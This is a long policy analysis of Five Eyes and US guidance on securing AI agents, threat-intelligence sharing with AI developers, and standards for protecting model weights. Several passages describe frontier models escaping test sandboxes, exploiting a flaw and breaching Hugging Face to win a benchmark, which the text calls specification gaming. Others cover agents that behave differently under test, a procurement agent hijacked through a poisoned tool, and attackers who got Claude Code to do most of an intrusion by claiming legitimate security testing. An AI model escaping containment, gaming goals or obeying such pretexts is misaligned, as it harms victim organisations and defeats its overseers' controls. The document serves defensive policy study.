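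To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. The principle of least privilege would limit each agent to the access its task requires. An agent that compares quotations needs to read prices but not make payments. The agencies recommend using separate agents for separate functions, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and regularly auditing privileges for drift.

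Over time, other agents in the organisation come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. Confirming important facts against a second source would help. For example, a payment agent could compare an approved invoice with the original order before releasing money. Authentication would not help, because the procurement agent really did send the messages.

An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses. The agencies don't say what kind of tool, but it could be a currency converter. They advise organisations to keep a list of approved tools and versions and to verify them regularly, which might catch the altered converter. A second control, validating whatever a tool returns, applies if the attacker has corrupted an approved version and nobody has noticed yet. A converter should return a number, so the system should reject a paragraph of instructions.

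Through the tool, the attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to do things that an ordinary user could not. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority persuades a trusted deputy to use its own. The control is to check, for every request, who sent it and whether that party is authorized to take the action. A currency converter isn't authorized to amend contracts, so its request would fail even though the agent itself could amend them.

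In the example, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action. For the highest-stakes actions, they also want several agents to agree. Monitoring for unusual patterns could also catch a change to a supplier's bank details made an hour before a large payment.

Finally, the logs look normal, which delays discovery. The agencies advise keeping agents in enclaves where they cannot write to the logs, but that wouldn't help here because the log correctly records that the trusted agent approved the payment. Investigators would need to know which tool the agent had used and what information it had received just before it acted. The agencies recommend logging both, along with independent monitoring that compares an agent's reports with the system's own records.

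Least privilege is the most effective of these controls. If the agent could only read quotations and draft orders, the attacker would gain little from controlling it. Human approval is probably the least dependable. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two engineers warn that agents which ask for permission too often train people to click "allow" without reading. If an agent sent a manager 400 requests a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take six hours and 40 minutes. The agencies reserve mandatory approval for high-impact actions, which reduces the number of requests, but they give no advice on what to do when there are still too many.

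The organisation could also have avoided this by following the guidance's main rule, which is to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Approving payments is not a low-risk task, so under that rule the organisation should not have assigned it to this agent.

### Only low-risk tasks?

The introduction to the joint guidance states that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Three paragraphs earlier, the guidance opens by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and "support mission-critical capabilities". CISA (2026) used similar words in its announcement.

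The two statements can be partly reconciled. An agent that sorts annual leave requests at a power station works in critical infrastructure but does a low-risk job. It is harder to see how an agent could support a mission-critical capability without handling anything sensitive. The agencies may have meant that organisations were already going too far and should pull back. If so, the guidance should have explained how to withdraw an agent from work it already does, or at least which uses to end first, but it covers neither.

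The detailed recommendations suggest that the agencies didn't expect readers to keep to the rule. They recommend that several agents and a human agree on "high stakes actions", but there would be little need for this if agents never took any. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence step by step, which only makes sense if organisations begin with low-risk work. In their conclusion, they advise "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". The document therefore presents low-risk work as both a limit and a starting point, and a reader could quote either.

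The guidance also leaves readers to decide what "low-risk" means. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact, their probability and whether someone can undo them. That is a better basis for a rule than classifying the overall task, because most tasks mix low-risk actions, such as reading a supplier's email, with dangerous ones, such as changing the supplier's bank details.

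Canada's federal government took a different approach in its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which tells its departments to consider agents only when they have clearly defined the intended outcomes, set explicit limits on decisions, made someone accountable, and can test, monitor and manage the risks. These conditions don't limit how important the task may be, and they give a manager a list to work through. But the last condition is difficult to meet. The Five Eyes agencies describe reliable validation of agent security as "nearly impossible" with existing methods, so a department that interpreted "test" strictly might not be able to use agents at all.

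Meanwhile, people have been using agents for far more than low-risk office work. The NIST engineers describe uses that include shopping on Amazon, software development and company security. They also report that people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, after which a company may be unable to tell the agent from the person.

This is a problem for the May guidance, which assumes that an organisation decides to deploy an agent and then controls it. An employee who gives a personal agent a work password has made that decision without telling anyone. The company's register of approved agents won't include it, and a rule that blocks unregistered agents won't stop it, because the agent logs in as the employee. A bank has even less control over the agents its customers send to its website, because it neither built nor operates them. NIST calls consumer use the greater challenge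 and says technical work on giving such agents their own credentials is still at an early stage. The six agencies addressed their advice to governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and included none for individuals.

### Agents as defenders

The rule is also in tension with the agencies' advice on cyber defence. In their June statement, seven weeks after the agent guidance, the same six agencies urged leaders to use AI to defend their networks. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because the June statement didn't mention agents and an organisation can use AI to search for flaws without letting it act. In its own post on the May guidance, which New Business reprinted, NCSC-UK had already told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks while noting that they can be useful in cyber defence.

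The conflict is plainer in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, which covers agents and refers readers to the joint guidance for more detail. In one scenario, an organisation's own testers give an AI model "relatively broad permissions" to study its systems, user accounts and known vulnerabilities. The model works out how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses to get in. The exercise is valuable, but it produces highly sensitive directions for breaking into the organisation. Elsewhere the directorate suggests that AI could carry out several incident responses in parallel "at machine speed", with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

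Defenders have a good reason to want agents that can act without approval. If an intruder can move through a network in minutes, a defence that waits for a person to approve each step will often be too late. But an agent that can disconnect servers could also shut down a hospital's systems by mistake, or because an attacker tricked it. Sorting actions by whether they can be undone would settle many of these cases. The agent might disconnect a single laptop without asking, since a technician can reconnect it later, but need approval before wiping a database.

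The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after an incident at OpenAI. The company had used a benchmark to test the hacking ability of a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with the usual safeguards switched off. To get the answers, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data.

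This is the specification gaming that the agencies had described in May. The models pursued the goal they were given and ignored limits that the people who set it took for granted. The guidance held up well on this point, but less well on testing. The agencies had recommended testing agents in sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, before putting them to work. OpenAI's sandbox failed, and the guidance said little about how to build one that a capable agent cannot leave.

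On 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) announced the joint guidance and advised limiting agents to low-risk tasks. By July, it was treating those tasks as a starting point. It concluded from the incident that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and that organisations should start with "lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It didn't present this as a change, and it referred readers to the May text, which still said to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks.

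### What an auditor could check

The May guidance doesn't claim to be a standard, but an auditor could check some of its recommendations with little rewriting.

| Recommendation | Possible check | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deny access to any agent that is not in the trusted registry | Try to connect an unregistered agent | A clear pass or fail |
| Authenticate both sides of every call between agents | Attempt a call without a valid certificate | A clear pass or fail |
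| Keep agents from writing to logs | Try to change a log entry from the agent's account | A clear pass or fail |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves | Submit a request and see what happens | A clear pass or fail |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Attempt each action on the organisation's list | A pass or fail, once the organisation has written a list |
| Limit privileges to the minimum an agent needs | Compare the permissions granted with those the agent used | Evidence, but two auditors could disagree about "minimum" |
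| Test for unexpected behaviour | Repeat the organisation's tests | How the agent behaved that day in those conditions |
| Build AI literacy | Ask for training records | That staff attended a course |

Auditors can get clear results only about the systems around the agent. They can establish that an agent is unable to delete a log, but not that it will never try. The agencies acknowledge that existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, vary from one scenario to another, and only partly reflect real working conditions. They also describe the relevant standards as immature. An agent that behaves differently under test would undermine even a well-designed evaluation.

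OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, has written tighter requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The first stable version contains 191 requirements, including chapters on agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Unlike the May recommendations, each requirement has a number and one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. A buyer can cite a particular requirement in a contract, which is one of the uses OWASP suggests.

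A requirement can be easy to check and still be weak. One in the OWASP standard reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A company could meet this by changing its agents' keys every five years. In an appendix to the joint guidance, the agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire as soon as the job is complete. That is much stricter, and an auditor could check it just as easily. The agencies could have made it a requirement, but they left it as one item in a long list.

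### Is cautious, general advice the right kind?

The agencies' decision to give general warnings rather than a checklist is defensible. In May 2026 nobody had a reliable way to test whether an agent was secure, so an official checklist might have given organisations unjustified confidence. General warnings also stay accurate for longer. The passage on specification gaming needed no correction after the OpenAI incident, whereas a detailed rule about the agents available in May might have.

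The familiar controls are probably also the right ones. The NIST engineers argue that shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access have troubled security teams for decades, and that existing standards address much of the problem. An organisation that has managed its employees' access properly can extend some of the same methods to agents, which is cheaper and quicker than developing new ones.

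Simple advice also spreads easily. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's note published within three weeks of the guidance, repeats the low-risk rule almost word for word. A security chief who wants to stop a reckless project can now cite advice from five governments, and "only low-risk tasks" is easier to use in that argument than a paragraph about cryptographic attestation.

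The guidance gives organisations already using agents for serious work a prohibition they have decided to ignore, followed by a long list of recommendations in no order of importance. The agencies do call privilege "a key concern" and discuss it before the other risks, but they do not say which recommendations a small firm should adopt first, or which ones an electricity company must have in place before connecting an agent to its control systems.

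Risks can be ranked even when knowledge is incomplete. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this year's list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, said the experts' views and the incident data matched most clearly on Excessive Agency, which now ranks third. He concluded that organisations should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. He has a commercial interest in that advice through his company, but the procurement example also supports it.

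Many organisations also couldn't carry out some of the recommendations. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, but a company that rents an agent sees only what the supplier chooses to show. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check the first one's tasks against policy, but if both run on the same model, a message that deceives one may well deceive the other. Their recommendations don't include using a different model for the check.

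On balance, the caution was reasonable for a first document on a fast-changing technology. However, the agencies should have set priorities, since they could have marked a dozen items as essential while keeping their advice general. The rule about low-risk tasks has become an even worse fit, because it describes fewer of the agents in use as organisations give them more responsibility.

### What has changed since May

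The six agencies don't appear to have revised the guidance. The New Zealand agency's page for it, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), was still dated 1 May months later and mentioned no newer version. In October, American agencies acting without their allies published further advice on agents.

By October, OpenAI's incident was one of several. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also said that their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

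The American response was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general.) It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. That description fits the frontier developers better than anything in the May guidance.

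The October advice is also tougher. In May the agencies told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". In October the American agencies told developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses, and to build their controls accordingly. They advised developers to limit an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, send that traffic through a monitored gateway, and test the controls before relying on them. If an agent escapes, developers should verify and strengthen containment before restarting it. Many of the items cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security goals, so a company that already uses the framework can see where those items fit.

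Johnson notes that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, had told Congress that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI supervision during testing because of the volume of data involved. The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors.

The October practices deal with a different kind of failure from the May guidance, so they don't replace it. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and they count an attacker's hidden commands as instructions. The fraud in the procurement example would not qualify, since the attacker told the agent what to do. A company needs the May guidance for agents that outsiders manipulate and the October practices for agents that exceed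 their limits by themselves. The British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, which co-wrote the May guidance, did not co-write the October practices.

OWASP has moved faster than the governments. In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a list of the ten main risks for agents. The first, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do. The six agencies listed this work in their further reading, although they complained in their guidance that existing frameworks concentrated on language models. In September 2026 the project also took over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which defines points in an agent's software where an outside program can inspect what the agent is doing and enforce a policy while it runs. If suppliers adopted the standard,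 customers could monitor rented agents far more closely than they can now. But adoption is voluntary, and the project depends partly on sponsorship from companies that sell security products.

Specialists still see basic work to be done. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. A framework for agents' permissions came third in importance, methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh, and a framework for managing the risks of agents tenth. Because some of the authors work for firms that sell auditing or agent monitoring, which they disclose, the paper went through independent review at RAND.

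NIST is the most likely source of official requirements in the United States, but its work on agents is at an early stage. It launched a standards initiative for them in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury expects that the results could eventually influence procurement rules, companies' checks on their suppliers, and supervision in regulated industries. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking companies how an agent might be identified on their networks in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

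NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to several uses of AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. It published the concept in August 2025. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent versions as proposals, and the latest available draft, from January, covered predictive AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, intended as a common vocabulary for later standards. The public can comment until 18 December.

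## How do allies share information about threats to AI, and what is held back?

The agencies could write their guidance on AI agents from general knowledge of computer security, but to warn about a particular attacker they need specific information, often collected in secret, and a way to get it to a company that can act on it. The Five Eyes agencies have long shared such information with each other, mostly as a matter of routine. Sharing it with private companies is slower and less certain, and the companies often know more about threats to AI than the agencies do.

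### From an intercept to a company's logs

Suppose that GCHQ, while reading a foreign hacking group's messages, learns that the group has stolen an engineer's password at an American AI developer and is using it from a particular server. The useful information is just the server's internet address, the engineer's account name and a date.

The analyst who writes the report has to classify it. The address looks harmless, but if it could only have come from the group's messages, the group would realize from a leak that someone was reading them and would know to change how it communicates. The report would probably be Top Secret, with a marking that lists the countries allowed to see it. Under the UKUSA agreement, the NSA would normally receive it without asking.

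Under originator control, the NSA needs GCHQ's consent to warn the developer, and the developer's head of security would need a clearance to read the original report. The usual way round both problems is a "tearline", a shorter version with the source removed and a lower classification. It might include only the warning that hackers are using stolen passwords from a certain address. If GCHQ has already written a tearline, the NSA can pass it on at once. Otherwise, the NSA has to ask, and GCHQ has to weigh the developer's possible loss against the possible loss of a source.

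Each deletion makes the warning safer to release but less useful. Without the account name, the developer has to check every engineer, and without the date it doesn't know how far back to search. If the hackers change servers every week, an address that takes a month to clear for release will match only old log entries, though those could still reveal an unnoticed break-in. Agencies can sometimes avoid the problem by finding the same fact in an unclassified source, such as a security firm's records, and citing that.

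Agencies can warn one company privately, but to reach the rest they publish an advisory, which describes an attacker's methods and usually lists technical traces to look for. Trade bodies then pass it on to their members, as the American Hospital Association did in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The notice also included a request for victims to report the date, time and location of an incident, and the equipment involved, to the FBI.

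Security clearance requirements slow the sharing of threat intelligence with private AI companies. Gekker and colleagues note that companies without suitable vetting cannot receive classified intelligence that might strengthen their security. A clearance investigation covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, among other things, and can include a polygraph test. American clearances also normally require US citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers. One alternative in the paper is a lighter check that uses parts of the clearance process, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

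Legal liability slows the flow of information from companies to government. A company that finds evidence of hackers in its logs may worry that customers will sue if it shares their data. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses much of this concern. It lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and one another (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026), and it protects those that follow its rules from liability.

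But Congress passed the law for only ten years. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), it expired on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November, lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, and was then extended to the end of September. The House of Representatives has since approved another extension, to 11 December 2026, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026). A company setting up a long-term sharing programme can't be sure that the protection will last as long as the programme.

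### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The best public examples of this process are the Five Eyes agencies' warnings about two Chinese state hacking groups, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon got into American power, water, transport and communications networks, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone and internet companies.

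| Advisory | Signatories | Technical detail released | Time since earliest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | NSA, CISA, FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Commands the hackers typed, file names and file hashes | More than four years |
| Volt Typhoon, February 2024 | The same, with three more American agencies | How the group got in through network equipment, stole passwords and kept its access | At least five years |
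| Salt Typhoon, December 2024 | CISA, NSA, FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Safer settings for telecoms equipment, but no list of the hackers' servers | Three years or more |
| Salt Typhoon and overlapping groups, August 2025 | Agencies from 13 countries: the Five Eyes, Czechia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain | Server addresses, the software flaws used, file hashes, detection rules and the names of three Chinese companies | About four years |

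Secrecy is probably not the main reason for the long delays. Volt Typhoon was hard to find because it used tools already built into Windows, a method called "living off the land". An ordinary administrator might type the same commands that the May 2023 advisory listed, and the agencies warned readers about false alarms. In February 2024 they disclosed that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. They haven't published when any agency first noticed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from finding the hackers and how much from approving a warning.

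The August 2025 advisory, which NSA announced on the 27th, shows that technical details can become less useful when they are shared after a long delay. Some of the addresses dated from August 2021. The agencies cautioned that the hackers might have stopped using them, and advised companies to investigate an address before blocking it. The description of the hackers' methods stayed useful longer. They had relied on known flaws, including one in Cisco equipment for which a fix had been available since 2018, so a telephone company could close that route by installing the fix, even if it didn't know the addresses.

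Allies had different reasons to sign. In the February 2024 advisory, the Canadian agency judged that the direct threat to Canada's infrastructure was lower than the threat to America's, but it expected disruption in the United States to spread across the border. Britain did not sign the December 2024 guidance on Salt Typhoon, and the agencies gave no reason. It signed the fuller advisory eight months later.

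These advisories show that allied agencies can agree on a detailed accusation against a powerful state and publish evidence that network engineers can use. Officials from ten other nations also joined the United States in an advisory on Russian military hackers, according to The Washington Times (2025), and NSA (2025) joined the FBI, CISA and more than 20 others in another on pro-Russian activists.

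### What the developers can see

The traces of Volt Typhoon were in the networks of power companies and water utilities, and in whatever the agencies had intercepted. When someone misuses a commercial AI model, many of the traces are in the developer's records, because every request passes through its servers. The developer can see what the user asked, how often, and from which account.

Anthropic published the best-known example in November 2025. In September it had noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to attack about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them.

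The attackers told the model that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent by themselves. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. The model sometimes reported stealing passwords that turned out not to work.

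Anthropic investigated for about ten days, during which it banned the accounts, told affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its report roughly two months after the first detection, much sooner than governments issued warnings about either Typhoon group, though Anthropic was investigating activity on its own service and needed no foreign agency's permission to publish. The report named no victims and included no server addresses or file hashes, so other defenders could learn from the method but couldn't search their logs for this group. Security researchers criticised the omission, and they also couldn't check the attribution to China.

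An intelligence agency might have been able to confirm who the hackers were, but only Anthropic could read their conversations with the model. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the leading American developers all watch for this kind of misuse, with mixed success. They also have a commercial reason to limit the checks, because stricter ones make their products harder to use.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

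Developers were also the first to present evidence of distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described the practice on a much larger scale. In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to help American companies defend themselves, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese laboratories much.

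On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

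American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly bought it through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also got access through cloud providers and through services that offer many models under one account and remove information about the user. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because a record of reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone.

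The agencies gave American AI companies three main recommendations. The first is to look for unusual patterns of use, such as a new account that reaches its limit immediately, or a personal subscription that generates as much traffic as a large business. The second is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. The Next Web objected that some suspects will be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers and have no way to find out. The third is to share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, because a company that splits a million requests among ten suppliers can look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

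The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company copied, but it contains some errors. The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates are wrong. The list of 18 models for Moonshot AI includes one that OpenAI had released for anyone to download, and it counts a Google image model twice, once under its nickname. These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists from several sources without checking them closely, but they don't refute the main accusation, which rests partly on separate disclosures by three developers.

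No ally co-signed the advisory. NSA announced it as the work of the three American agencies, although it called for a coordinated response that included "allied nations". Nobody has publicly explained why no ally signed. Washington may not have asked. Allies may also have been reluctant, since the main victims were American companies and much of the conduct was a breach of those companies' terms of use. To check the claims, an allied agency would have needed either American intelligence or the developers' customer records. The Next Web noted that documents of this kind tend to appear shortly before governments start to discuss sanctions, which an ally might not want to support. Allied review might have caught the problem with the dates.

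The advisory did spread quickly within the United States. Two days after its release, WaterISAC's notice on the distillation campaigns (2026) passed it to water utilities. WaterISAC noted that the advice was meant for AI developers, but suggested that utilities could still ask AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

### A sharing centre for AI

Companies in the water sector pool warnings about attacks through WaterISAC, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Finance, energy and healthcare have ISACs too. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC, which Cybersecurity Dive noted would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, a senior CISA official could not say when it would be finished and described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA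 official says* (2026).

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on the sabotage of AI models, argue that the planned AI-ISAC would serve the wrong companies. The Action Plan describes a centre that would share threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which they read as covering power companies and hospitals that use AI, but not the developers of frontier models. The wording doesn't strictly exclude developers, but the concern is reasonable. A centre set up to warn hospitals about criminals tricking their scheduling agents might never collect the information developers need, such as warnings that a foreign service is trying to recruit their engineers or poison their training data.

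Banerjee and Aarne's alternative would bring together five frontier developers, four operators of large data centres, and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and live alerts, and the companies would supply incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit protection under antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. They warn that existing exemptions may not cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning.

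Uncertainty about antitrust law is already keeping American developers from working together to stop distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They do have a private agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, whose members committed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that the government takes no part in it and that it lacks the legal protection needed to share commercially sensitive details.

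The NSA's AI Security Center, created in 2023, belongs to the part of the agency that works with private companies. Gekker and colleagues suggest expanding its role so that it tells AI companies, in unclassified form, how foreign states try to recruit or deceive company staff. People without clearances could then receive some of the most useful information, since a warning about fake job applicants doesn't need to reveal how the agency learned of them.

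The US government has kept adding other channels. *Defending Cyberspace* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes an executive order that proposed a federal clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. That would help organisations that run software more than developers of frontier models. According to CyberScoop, a CISA programme called ANCHOR-CI lets the agency's director add individual companies to an existing critical infrastructure sector. This might be a quick way to bring in AI developers. But CISA's position is uncertain. In November, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA was missing from the public discussion of a new White House task force on AI. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

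### Why information sharing ranked second

RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the exercise behind the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. They invited 30 people to preliminary interviews and spoke to five, including one from the British government. They also drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects and scored each one for importance from 1 to 5.

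The researchers converted these scores to a steeper scale before averaging them. A 5 became 100 points, a 4 became 10, a 3 became 1, a 2 became zero and a 1 became minus 10. They intended the conversion to match the wording of the scoring guide. As a result, a project's rank depends mostly on how many people gave it a 5.

A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first with 46.89 points. A proposal for the government to share intelligence about threats with AI laboratories came second with 46.75. The experts thought it was less important to have a new central organisation, such as an AI-ISAC, to carry this intelligence. That separate proposal came seventh with 37.89. The researchers later merged the second- and seventh-place proposals with a plan for reporting incidents, under the heading "information and incident sharing".

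Intelligence sharing's exact rank doesn't mean much. At most 14 experts scored it, so if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen by at least 6.4 points, enough to put it fifth. But the experts disagreed less about intelligence sharing than about deterrence, so its place near the top is more certain than its exact rank.

Gekker and colleagues give several reasons why sharing threat information matters. Foreign intelligence services attack many laboratories, and no single company can deal with them alone. When one laboratory discovers a new kind of attack, the others may not learn of it until it is used on them. A handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and it goes out of date within months. The reasons are good, but subject experts wrote them after the workshop, so they may not be the ones the participants had in mind.

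Intelligence sharing did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. It scored 0.14, while a public library of security tools and training materials scored 2.29, although the experts considered the library far less important. The low score seems fair, given the clearances, consents and legal protections that intelligence sharing requires.

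### What allies can get from these channels

Very little is public about allied access to the American channels. Allied cyber agencies have co-signed guidance from the NSA's AI Security Center, but it is not publicly known whether they, or AI companies in their countries, can use its other services. The Action Plan describes the AI-ISAC in terms of American infrastructure. Every agency on Banerjee and Aarne's list of members is American, though one of the listed developers, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. An AI-ISAC could admit foreign members, as the financial sector's centre does, but someone would have to decide which countries qualify and what their companies may see.

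Allied governments have at least heard the accusations of distillation. A State Department cable told American diplomats to raise the subject with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. But a diplomat's briefing doesn't include the account records that a British or Canadian cloud provider would need to find the accused customers on its own servers.

The UKUSA agreement probably doesn't fill this gap, because it covers communications intelligence and a developer's logs aren't intercepts. If the NSA intercepted a message about a distillation campaign, its allies could expect to see it unless Washington made an exception. But if Anthropic voluntarily gives the FBI a list of suspicious accounts, the presumption of sharing doesn't apply, and the American government can pass the list on or keep it, even when the victims are abroad. The thirty targets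 in Anthropic's report were in several countries, and the report did not name the authorities the company had contacted. An allied government could have heard about an attack on one of its banks from Anthropic, Washington or the bank itself, or it could have heard nothing.

Gekker and colleagues mention that future partnerships between governments and companies could include agreements between allies to share intelligence on AI threats. Such an agreement would have to cover companies' reports as well as agencies' intercepts, and companies would need to know in advance which foreign governments might read their reports.

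## Can these channels set standards for protecting model weights?

With better intelligence sharing, developers would know more about who is trying to steal their model weights, but the weights wouldn't be any harder to steal. Protecting them takes strong defences, which outsiders could check against a standard. A non-profit group, working with security staff from AI companies, has already written a detailed draft standard for the highest level of protection. Its measures go far beyond those in the Five Eyes agencies' joint guidance. The agencies have a great deal of the knowledge needed for such a standard, but they can't make developers follow it.

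### Five levels of protection

The security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Six worked on national security for government, and 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are routine, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, sending a spy to apply for a job, picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off, and seizing the building by military force. Attackers have already used most of the 38 against other organisations.

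The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority. With the experts' help, they scored how likely each class was to succeed with each attack, from 1 to 5. They generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that worried only about criminals could ignore them.

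| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor; software updates normally within two weeks | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops, with 256-bit encryption | No number set |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A small number of central copies, which staff can use but not read directly | Two |
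| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Eight |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3's rule that staff can't read the weights directly is harder to apply than it sounds, because an engineer could copy the whole model by running a program that returns a single weight a trillion times. Security staff therefore have to consider what a tool could reveal through repeated use.

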